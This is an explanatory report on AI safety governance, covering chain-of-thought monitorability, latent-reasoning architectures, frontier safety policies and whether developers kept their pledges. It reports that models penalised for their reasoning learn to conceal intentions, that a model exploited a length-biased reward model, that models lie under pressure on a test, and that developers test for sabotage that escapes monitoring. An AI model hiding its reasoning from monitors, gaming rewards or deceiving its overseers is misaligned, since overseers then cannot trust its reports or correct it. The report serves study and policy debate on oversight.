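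Nobody lobbied for the method, and no agreement or law required it. The leading developer tried to keep it private, for commercial reasons among others, but had it to itself for only about ten weeks. Adding the method to an existing model cost a few hundred thousand dollars. The short lead on such an inexpensive method matters for any company that hopes to make AI safer by getting ahead and staying ahead.

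The safety work that accompanied o1 did not spread with its training method. OpenAI had taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them, and reported that the model answered 93% of difficult harmful prompts safely, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek describes R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and warns that users who trick R1 into helping with something dangerous may get a more workable plan than a weaker model would give. The two companies used different tests, so the comparison is rough. DeepSeek adds a separate filter to its own service, but people who download R1 can run it without the filter and train away its remaining protections.

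## The rule against grading a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it acts, and people who read it sometimes find the model planning to cheat. Developers began training models this way to solve harder problems, and being able to read the models' plans was a side benefit. Many safety researchers want to protect that benefit with a rule that developers reward a model for its answers and actions, never for what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI recommended roughly this in March 2025. An industry body has since endorsed a weaker version. OpenAI and Anthropic have both broken the rule by accident, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have trained models in ways it forbids.

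### What the rule forbids

Let $z$ be the chain of thought and $y$ the answer or action that follows it. The rule allows a reward $r(y)$ but not $r(y, z)$. In the divisor problem, two attempts that both end in 24 earn the same reward, even if the chain of thought is careful reasoning in one and an admitted guess in the other. Training still changes the chain of thought, but making it look good to a reader does not raise the reward.

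Researchers at OpenAI found that penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought can teach it to conceal its intentions. OpenAI conceded that such training might improve results in the short run, but recommended against "strong optimization pressure" on the reasoning of leading models until someone finds a way to prevent this concealment. Unedited reasoning can break a company's own content rules, so OpenAI suggested showing customers a summary written by a separate model.

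The recommendation reversed some older advice. A few years earlier, safety researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had written in favour of process supervision, which means rewarding each reasoning step that people would endorse. They worried that a model rewarded only for results would achieve them in ways nobody understood. Rewarding results later worked better than process supervision, and the reasoning it produced was fairly readable.

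### Two joint statements

In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, the UK's AI Security Institute and several smaller groups published a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). It is about how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing, which the paper calls monitorability. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed it. None of the 41 worked at xAI or a Chinese developer, and all of them signed for themselves, not their employers.

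They wanted developers to create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that developers issue with new models), and consider the results when deciding what to train and release. The wording is weaker for steps that would burden developers more. Developers "should" publish their results, unless the tests turn out to have no safety value. They "should consider" monitorability when they train or deploy a model. If a new architecture would make the reasoning unreadable, they "might consider whether to proceed", and explain their decision in the system card if they release the model.

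The rule against grading isn't among these requests, though Korbak and colleagues list direct grading as one of four threats to readable reasoning. Another is more reinforcement learning, which could make a model's text drift from ordinary language. A third is indirect pressure. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so rewards for pleasant answers can change the reasoning too. The fourth is an architecture that lets a model reason without text. A developer could follow the rule and still lose readable reasoning to any of the other three.

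Part of the weakness was deliberate. Korbak and colleagues thought it plausible that some form of process supervision would make models much safer, and they didn't want a fixed commitment to rule it out. They give the example of a developer accepting a small loss of monitorability for a large gain in alignment. Also, 41 people from competing organisations probably wouldn't have agreed on anything much stricter.

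In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter thought the caution was wise. He argued that developers had abandoned process supervision as soon as rewarding results proved more useful, and that they would abandon a rule against grading the reasoning just as quickly. Others disagreed about the history, saying that only a minority of safety researchers had ever treated process supervision as something developers must not give up. Another commenter pointed out that the paper didn't commit anyone to anything, but thought it had at least made the danger common knowledge among developers.

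The next statement came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Issue Brief* (January 2026) on monitorability recommended that developers, "all else equal", prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". It also recommended, again all else equal, that they prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long calculations, at least until researchers can learn as much by examining a network's internal workings.

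The Forum's recommendations go further than the position paper because they state the rule and apply the same preference to architectures. But the Forum added that other considerations, such as process supervision, may override its recommendations. "All else equal" is a large exception in a competitive industry, where developers usually consider a new architecture because it is cheaper or better.

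The Forum also declined to recommend that developers publish their models' reasoning. If the public could read it, companies would face pressure to clean it up. This makes sense, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the reasoning is still informative.

### Who keeps the rule

OpenAI has made the clearest statements. In August 2025 it told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide misaligned reasoning. That month it also released two open-weight models whose full reasoning anyone can read. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes training them with methods similar to those used for its reasoning model o3, and OpenAI said it had not directly optimised either model's chains of thought. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How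 OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these included not showing a model's reasoning to automated graders. OpenAI presented the guidelines as best practices it expected to revise.

Anthropic has said for some models, but not others, whether training graded their reasoning. In March 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, quoted a commentator who said that Anthropic had the same policy as OpenAI. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September, Anthropic discussed whether the model's reasoning was faithful but not whether training had graded it. After critics pointed this out, Anthropic addressed the question for both Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in the Haiku card. It omitted the question again from the card for Opus 4.5, about a month later.

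Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists the cases in which Anthropic has admitted that graders saw its models' reasoning. Graders saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because staff had not decided whether to avoid this. A technical error exposed a small part of Opus 4.6's reasoning to graders near the end of its training. A separate error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

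Redwood, a research group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, thinks Anthropic could have found the larger error in a few hours. If a fraction $p$ of episodes is affected, a person who inspects $n$ random records of what the graders received will find at least one bad record with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.08$ and $n = 100$, the chance of finding at least one affected episode is 99.98%. The earlier error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. An automated check that changes only the reasoning in an episode and tests whether the reward changes would do better. Redwood estimates that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

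In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI then built an automatic check, ran it over its past training, and found that it had made the mistake too. Graders had read the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The affected grader scored 1.5% of that model's attempts.

OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little harm. The graders' scores were about the same whether or not they could see the reasoning, and the models' results on a monitorability test stayed level. OpenAI also repeated GPT-5.4 Instant's training without the fault and got a similar test result. OpenAI showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood, which published its own assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Buck Shlegeris and his colleagues there mostly agreed with OpenAI, judging that the evidence removed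 about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is about rare events. Suppose a model mentioned a troubling goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then. That would be

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (Redwood gives a figure ten times as high, apparently a slip.) OpenAI's averages would not have revealed an effect that small, yet the training run was so large that it might still have taught the model to leave such remarks out. Redwood put the chance that something of this kind happened at perhaps 3%. An outsider can't do much better without knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which is a commercial secret.

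These lapses are relevant to the claim that one company can adopt a practice without outside enforcement. Managers at both companies had the authority to keep graders away from the reasoning, and the necessary checks would have required few resources. The rule failed because nobody was reliably checking for violations. Redwood guesses that many teams at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, and that no single person was responsible for catching this error across all the tasks.

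When a safety researcher compared the companies' disclosures in autumn 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they graded their models' reasoning. Several Google DeepMind researchers had already signed the position paper.

Some Chinese developers describe their training in more detail, and what they describe conflicts with the rule. When DeepSeek trained R1, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final answer, but the one for harmlessness scored the chain of thought as well. MiniMax trained its M1 model's reasoning heavily against a reward model that turned out to give long texts higher scores, and the company had to adjust the reward model repeatedly as M1 learned to exploit this. Alibaba removed examples with guesswork or incomprehensible passages before training Qwen3 to imitate the rest, but didn't say whether later rewards depended on the reasoning.

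| | Developer | What it has said | What is known about its training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated practice, with lapses** | OpenAI | Recommended against strong pressure on reasoning (2025); said automated graders should not see it (2026) | Graders accidentally read some reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking and other models |
| | Anthropic | Addressed the question for some models and not for others | Graders read some reasoning of Opus 4, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview |
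| **Silence** | Google DeepMind | Nothing as of autumn 2025 | Unknown |
| | xAI | Nothing as of autumn 2025 | Unknown |
| | Alibaba (Qwen3) | Does not say whether rewards depended on reasoning | Filtered the examples of reasoning that the model imitated |
| **Contrary practice** | DeepSeek (R1) | Reports grading the reasoning | Rewarded harmless reasoning and reasoning in a single language |
| | MiniMax (M1) | Reports grading the reasoning | Trained reasoning heavily against a reward model |

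The table probably makes the open developers look worse than they are relative to the others. DeepSeek and MiniMax appear in the last group because they published their methods, and a developer that hasn't published its methods may be doing the same thing. Open developers also have a stronger motive to grade reasoning, because anyone who downloads their models can read it and they can't hide offensive passages behind a summary. OpenAI's two open-weight models show that a company can release raw reasoning anyway, though few companies have had as much reason to set an example.

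*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes that developers report four things: whether a model's reasoning reads naturally, whether it faithfully reflects what determines the answer, how well monitoring detects misbehavior, and how much the reasoning adds to what a monitor could find without it. It also asks developers to let third parties read the reasoning. In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company reported all four, but each was reported by at least one of them. So it's hard for any of them to argue that the missing figures are impossible to produce or too sensitive to share.

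### What restraint could cost

Apart from the engineering work, developers give up little by following the rule against grading. They might have to give up much more to preserve an architecture that has to reason in text.

In an ordinary transformer, the calculation for each token passes through the blocks once, from first to last. A late block can't send its results back to an earlier one. The only way to continue the calculation is to write a token and read it back in at the bottom. If a problem requires $S$ steps in sequence and the model has $L$ blocks, it therefore has to write at least about

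$$\frac{S}{L}$$

tokens. The larger of OpenAI's open-weight models has 36 blocks. Counting each block as one step, a calculation of 3,600 steps would take it at least 100 tokens. Korbak and colleagues think this is why current models have to think out loud on hard tasks. It doesn't guarantee that people can understand what the models write, but models learn from human text and by default use words much as people do.

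Text also carries little information per token. OpenAI's open-weight models choose each token from a vocabulary of 201,088, so a token can carry at most $\log_2 201{,}088 \approx 17.6$ bits, whereas the vector that each block passes to the next has 2,880 numbers. A model that could feed such vectors back into itself would keep more of each intermediate result and would not have to put it into words. Researchers call this latent reasoning, or neuralese.

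OpenAI took a step in this direction with GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026. Astra uses recurrent depth, which sends information from a later block back to an earlier one, so that the model uses some blocks at least twice before it writes a token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that a model with 100 blocks that uses each one twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, while needing less memory and costing less to run. In the example above, using every block twice would reduce the minimum from 100 tokens to 50.

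OpenAI's system card for Astra reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. In an independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved 20% of such tasks, for example, Astra would have solved about 68%. Recurrent depth may not be the only cause, since more capable models tend to need less written reasoning.

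Astra could also control what it wrote in its chain of thought much better than its predecessors could. That March, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which treated models' weak control as reassuring, but six months later that reassurance no longer held.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to critics that the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This fairly answers the charge that Astra does unlimited reasoning between tokens, but not the worry that OpenAI or a competitor will use more loops next time if the first ones made the model better and cheaper.

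*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, defines the "monitorability tax" as what a developer gives up by keeping its models monitorable, compared with the benefit to society. As with other safety spending, each developer would fear being undercut by a rival that didn't keep its models monitorable.

The size of the tax should determine the remedy. Companies might accept a small tax voluntarily, while a larger one would call for national laws or an international agreement. Whatever its size, Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results, governments work out how to verify compliance, and researchers look for ways to oversee the new architectures in case they replace the old ones.

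Developers already pay a version of this tax when they choose the size of a model. Inc. Russia reports that in earlier OpenAI research, a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a larger model with a short one. The small model was easier to monitor but used more computation. A company that answers millions of requests would pay noticeably more for computing, while its customers would see only a slower answer. Reasoning models also cost more, but customers paid for them because they got better answers.

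### Agree on an outcome or ban an architecture?

In August 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and one of the position paper's 41 authors, asked what a ban on latent reasoning or on grading the chain of thought should look like. He wrote that developers' risk reports depend heavily on the claim that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without being caught, and that this claim depends on readable reasoning. In his view, practices that make reasoning harder to read are bad almost entirely because they weaken this defence against sabotage.

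He therefore proposed a rule about outcomes. Developers would agree to use a model inside the company only if, in demanding tests, it failed to complete serious sabotage undetected. They could oversee the model by any method they used in practice, including methods that examine its internal workings. He suggested starting with a step short of a full ban, such as a joint statement by the companies or a transparency requirement.

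Hubinger thought people on both sides of the argument could accept this rule. Some researchers believe that grading the reasoning could make models more open, or that researchers will learn to interpret latent reasoning directly. If they are right, their models will pass. If a model fails, the developer can improve its oversight or undo the change that caused the problem. Unlike a ban on one architecture, the rule would also apply if reasoning became unreadable for some other reason, such as scale.

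The main reply was that such a rule would apply too late. By the time of the tests, many people have worked hard on the model and the company badly wants to use it. Staff would argue over whether the tests were demanding enough and whether some improvement in oversight had fixed the problem, and they would tend to decide in favor of deployment. Retraining the model with a different architecture would be extremely expensive, so the company would probably settle for a partial repair. A ban on the architecture would apply before the company spent money on training.

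The same critic objected that tests cover only the misbehavior their designers thought of, whereas people who read a model's reasoning sometimes find things they were not looking for. A model could pass every test even after its reasoning had become much less useful for such discoveries. He would combine the two rules. He also preferred publishing test results, with an outside body vouching for the methods, over setting a pass mark that developers would try to game.

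A defender of the outcome rule answered that it is easier to get a new architecture withdrawn once there is clear evidence that it does harm. The critic doubted that the evidence would come in time. Suppose that the amount of reasoning a model can do without text doubles with each generation under the old architecture and triples under the new one. After one generation the new model is ahead by a factor of 1.5, which could easily pass for ordinary progress. After four generations the factor is

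$$\left(\frac{3}{2}\right)^4 \approx 5.1,$$

but by then the developer has built its hardware, software and staff around the new design.

Others disagreed about which rule would be easier to write down. One thought "latent reasoning" and "training against the chain of thought" were too vague for binding rules, so only an outcome could be enforced. Another replied in effect that this was true of gradual drift in the text, but not of architectures that let a model think for an unlimited number of steps without writing, because those have a precise mathematical definition. He gave these architectures only about a 25% chance of becoming a problem, but thought they could quickly become much more dangerous than drift. A more basic objection was that developers had recently failed to catch serious misbehavior by their models, so their claims about monitoring deserved less trust.

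Astra came out within weeks of this exchange and mostly supports the critic. OpenAI measured a substantial loss of monitorability, published the result and released the model. However, OpenAI does sometimes hold back a finished model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions GPT-6.1 Astra as one that needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Also, a definition aimed at unlimited latent reasoning would not have covered Astra, whose extra depth is limited. An architecture rule would need to set a maximum depth, and a developer that wanted slightly more could easily argue for raising it.

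### After Astra

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on the position paper, and Wang was a co-author. All three had since joined OpenAI, and Balesni said they were pressing there for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes Balesni's earlier view that a proposal to avoid neuralese was among the most important things the industry could do to reduce the risk from AI.

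KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three said publicly that they believed OpenAI had fired them for speaking out on safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said they had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide which account is right. Either way, an effort to persuade the whole field lost three of its main advocates inside a leading developer.

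In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI and its rivals not to go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while safety still depends on it. OpenAI replied on 9 October and agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement, which describes the problem as one that a single company can't solve. The statement doesn't say what OpenAI would commit to or whether it would act before its rivals.

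OpenAI has been more willing to measure the problem. On 10 November a team there published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), which looked at how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text in pretraining could do more without written reasoning, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. Both measures are imperfect substitutes for monitorability, and in some tests the models with more control were no better at escaping detection. Still, the team concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

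This limits what the rule against grading can achieve. The aim of pretraining is better text prediction, which no developer will give up to keep reasoning readable. Redwood had already warned activists and company staff against focusing too much on accidental grading, because other influences may matter more. One is the common practice of training new models on the output of old ones, which can teach the new models to leave out whatever the old ones learned to leave out.

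Later that month OpenAI said that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. It also let in outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. If Apollo can publish its findings in full, they will be better evidence about one developer's conduct than any statement in the table.

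Meanwhile, some researchers question whether the rule is the right one. In December Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, presented a method that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output:

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z).$$

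Here $H$ is uncertainty in bits. If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. If its reasoning always lets a reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, $H(Y \mid Z)$ is 0.47, so the reasoning provides 0.53 bits. The reward needs no judge to decide which thoughts are acceptable. Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tried this reward on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative. Monitorability improved in all three, and also in models they had not tampered with.

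A strict ban on rewards that depend on the reasoning, $r(y,z)$, would forbid this method. It would also forbid DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in one language, which probably makes the text easier to read. A looser rule could forbid only rewards that make reasoning look harmless, but it would be harder to enforce, because someone would have to judge what each reward is for, whereas a program can check whether a reward depends on the reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic both failed to keep even the strict rule.

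## Written safety policies and pledges to admit outside evaluators

Developers have made their promises about a model's reasoning in blog posts and system cards, but they have published formal policies on when a model is too dangerous to train or release. These frontier safety policies set out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The number of companies with such a policy grew from one to twelve in about eighteen months, but many of the promises became weaker as the practice spread. Until the autumn of 2026, the companies mostly judged for themselves whether they had kept their promises.

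### Promises that begin with "if"

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September that year, and ARC Evals set out its general proposal a week later. Under the proposal, a developer states which capabilities its present safeguards can handle, which tests would show that a model has exceeded those capabilities, and what it will do in that case, including pausing if better safeguards aren't ready. The developer also gives outsiders some way to check. People who disagree about whether today's models are dangerous can still agree on what a dangerous model would be able to do, and the promise requires little of companies until somebody builds one.

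Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs. It put its 2023 models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if, for example, it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already do. Anthropic promised to test for this after every fourfold increase in effective computation (computation adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months. It also promised to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the level 3 safeguards, the first time it had applied them, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

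A promise of this kind has the form

$$c \ge T \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{no release until } s \ge s_T,$$

where $c$ is the measured capability, $T$ is the threshold, $s$ is the strength of the developer's safeguards, and $s_T$ is the strength the policy demands at that threshold.

Elon Musk's company xAI (SpaceXAI since a merger in 2026) chose an unusually precise threshold. It used MASK, a test that finds out what a model takes to be true and then puts it under pressure to say something else. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI's policy of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49% and passed. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but must mean the rate of lying, since she places it just below the threshold.)

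A single score that close to the line is weak evidence. If the test has 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.016,$$

or 1.6 percentage points. A model that really lied 51% of the time would pass about one test in four by luck. A developer that tried five versions of such a model would have a better than three in four chance of finding one that passed. Anthropic's first policy allowed for errors like this by setting its tests to give warning some way before the dangerous level.

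Most thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's later threshold for weapons, for example, was whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use one. Staff have to judge this from experiments that each test only part of the question, so two honest people can disagree about whether the same results show that a model has reached the threshold.

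### From one policy to twelve

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, governments persuaded sixteen companies to promise to write such policies too. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba signed in Seoul. The number of signatories later rose to twenty. By March 2025 METR could compare twelve published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

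METR found many of the same parts in the twelve policies, such as capability thresholds, protection of the model's parameters against theft, and conditions for stopping deployment or development. The companies differed in what they bound themselves to do:

| Developer | First policy | Trigger | What the developer promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | A model reaches the next safety level | To pause until the matching safeguards are ready (dropped in February 2026) |
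| OpenAI | December 2023 | "High" or "Critical" capability in areas such as cyberattacks | Since April 2025: safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | A response plan that could include holding back release or development |
| Meta | February 2025 | "High" or "Critical" risk of a catastrophic outcome | No release at High, and a halt to development at Critical |
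| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Since August 2025: for example, lying more than 50% of the time on MASK | No deployment |

The companies in Seoul agreed to set thresholds but did not agree on what they should be. This made the commitment easy to sign, and a company could meet it with a document that contained very little detail. Gallagher describes xAI's draft of February 2025 as largely placeholders, and the fuller version came six months after the deadline. OpenAI's revision of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google's policy similarly lets Google take rivals into account.

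More companies had safety policies than ran the tests those policies rely on. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities that could help terrorists with biological or cyber attacks. It also cites the Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, which graded companies on their Seoul promises and gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or below. The testing figure is harder to dismiss than the grades, which depend on what a campaigning group thinks companies should do.

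### Did the companies keep their word?

The most systematic evidence concerns an earlier set of promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues wrote a detailed scoring guide for the eight commitments and applied it to what each of the sixteen companies had publicly disclosed. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a reference page, collects these results:

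| Commitment | Average score | Companies that scored zero | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model parameters | 17% | 11 of 16 | Anthropic, 75% |
| Helping outsiders report flaws | 34.4% | 8 of 16 | OpenAI, 100% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 48% | 6 of 16 | Google, 85% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 62% | 3 of 16 | OpenAI, 100% |
| Sharing safety research | 71% | 2 of 16 | Several companies |

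The companies averaged 53% overall. The first seven averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6%. Some of this gap may reflect how well the commitments fitted each group, since the first group had negotiated them and the second included firms such as Salesforce and Palantir, whose main business is not training leading models.

Wang and colleagues could score only what they could see, so a company that scored zero in this study may still have done something. Companies have a fair reason to keep quiet about how they guard their models. But if outsiders can't distinguish a well-guarded company from a careless one, competitors can't either, and each may assume that the others are saving money by guarding their models less.

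The Midas Project looks for breaches of specific promises. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as High in cybersecurity. The group argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour under OpenAI's framework. Deep in its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI also says it has no robust test for that ability. If so, its reading makes the promise almost empty, because a condition the company can't measure is unlikely to trigger the safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both found the wording clear.

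Google's case began a week later, when it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's puzzle test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised a new evaluation for any "material increase in performance." A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the old evaluations applied, and later that Google had done additional tests and found the model safe to launch. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. The Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro since the update. That is a guess, but the complaint doesn't depend on it, because a rise from 31% to 85% looks like a material increase whichever model produced it. If Google did run the additional tests, its failure was not publishing them.

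The evidence against xAI is the clearest because its threshold was a number. One week after publishing the 50% rule, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher thinks dishonesty is, if anything, more dangerous in a model that acts on a computer by itself. The episode also shows why a company might prefer vague thresholds, since OpenAI and Google could argue about what theirs meant.

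### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0 and dropped the commitment to pause if it could not meet its safety thresholds. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It replaced the old pledge with published roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

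Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, attributed the change to the pressure the pledge put on judgment inside the company. If a model crossed certain thresholds, Anthropic would have to slow down at great commercial cost while its rivals kept building. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities," though Karnofsky didn't believe that Anthropic had actually made unreasonable judgments because of it. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, who also led the work on scaling laws, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead."

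Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this in July 2024, arguing that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. In their view, the investors and cloud companies that pay for training runs will not tolerate safety promises that reduce their returns, so even a company with sincere founders has to behave like any other to keep its funding.

Gallagher draws nearly the same lesson as Kaplan. She thinks the policy's requirements were sound and that it failed because it applied only to Anthropic. But Kaplan's answer was to loosen the company's own commitment, while Gallagher wants the law to hold every company to a strict one.

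In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) object that under both versions of the policy, the company that a threshold would restrain also defines the threshold, runs the tests and enforces the result. They compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing employees carried out much of the plane's safety certification on the American regulator's behalf, and its flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. They also describe how pressure to keep to the launch schedule reversed the burden of proof before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers who wanted to wait had to show that a launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe.

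Anthropic's old pledge put the burden of justification on those who wanted to continue. Without it, someone inside the company has to argue for delay each time. However, Barkett and colleagues studied only disasters, and they concede that such cases can't show how often this kind of drift ends in disaster.

Karnofsky's argument deserves some weight, because a rule that punishes a company for finding a danger does discourage it from looking. But dropping the rule only partly solves that problem, since a company about to sell shares to the public would still rather not announce that its models have crossed a danger threshold.

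### What lawmakers took from the policies

Legislators in Europe and the United States have since required some developers to write a safety policy. CSIS found that all the rules it compared require developers to write a policy, publish at least part of it, assess each model's risks, and reduce those risks. It attributes the similarity partly to the same few companies, academics and campaigners advising lawmakers in several places.

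Stricter proposals mostly failed. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have placed duties on auditors and cloud providers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Drafts of its successor, SB 53, and of New York's RAISE Act included outside audits at some stage, but legislators removed them from the final versions, while Illinois kept its audit requirement.

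| Rules | Whom they bind | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with the heaviest duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Optional |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Mandatory, with two exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue of at least $500 million | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any |
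| New York RAISE Act | The same group as in California | The same as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the models it covers, and their outside evaluators | Mandatory |

The EU code gives companies a detailed way to show that they are meeting the Act's broad duties. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to find its own way to prove that it does. A signatory may skip the outside evaluation if its model resembles one already considered safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Most other leading American developers signed the whole code. The main Chinese developers didn't sign.

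The thresholds exclude some capable developers. DeepSeek trained V3, the base of R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion active parameters. By the formula for training computation, this took

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one, for a model that became o1's equal at contest mathematics. The European AI Office can place a smaller model in the top tier by naming it. California considered a weaker form of that power and dropped it. An early draft of the RAISE Act covered some cheaper models, in response to R1, but New York's legislators removed this as well.

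Outsiders can't easily tell which of the largest developers the American laws cover. CSIS used public estimates from May 2026 that put only three models, from xAI and OpenAI, above 10²⁶ training operations. This count is probably too low, because leading developers no longer publish their training computation. Anthropic wasn't on the list, yet it had already written a document to comply with SB 53.

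Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes, separate from its scaling policy. Gallagher considers the framework a warning. It defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises in the scaling policy stayed voluntary, so Anthropic was free to drop one two months later. An auditor checking Anthropic against the less detailed framework would probably find that it complied. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion when Gallagher wrote.

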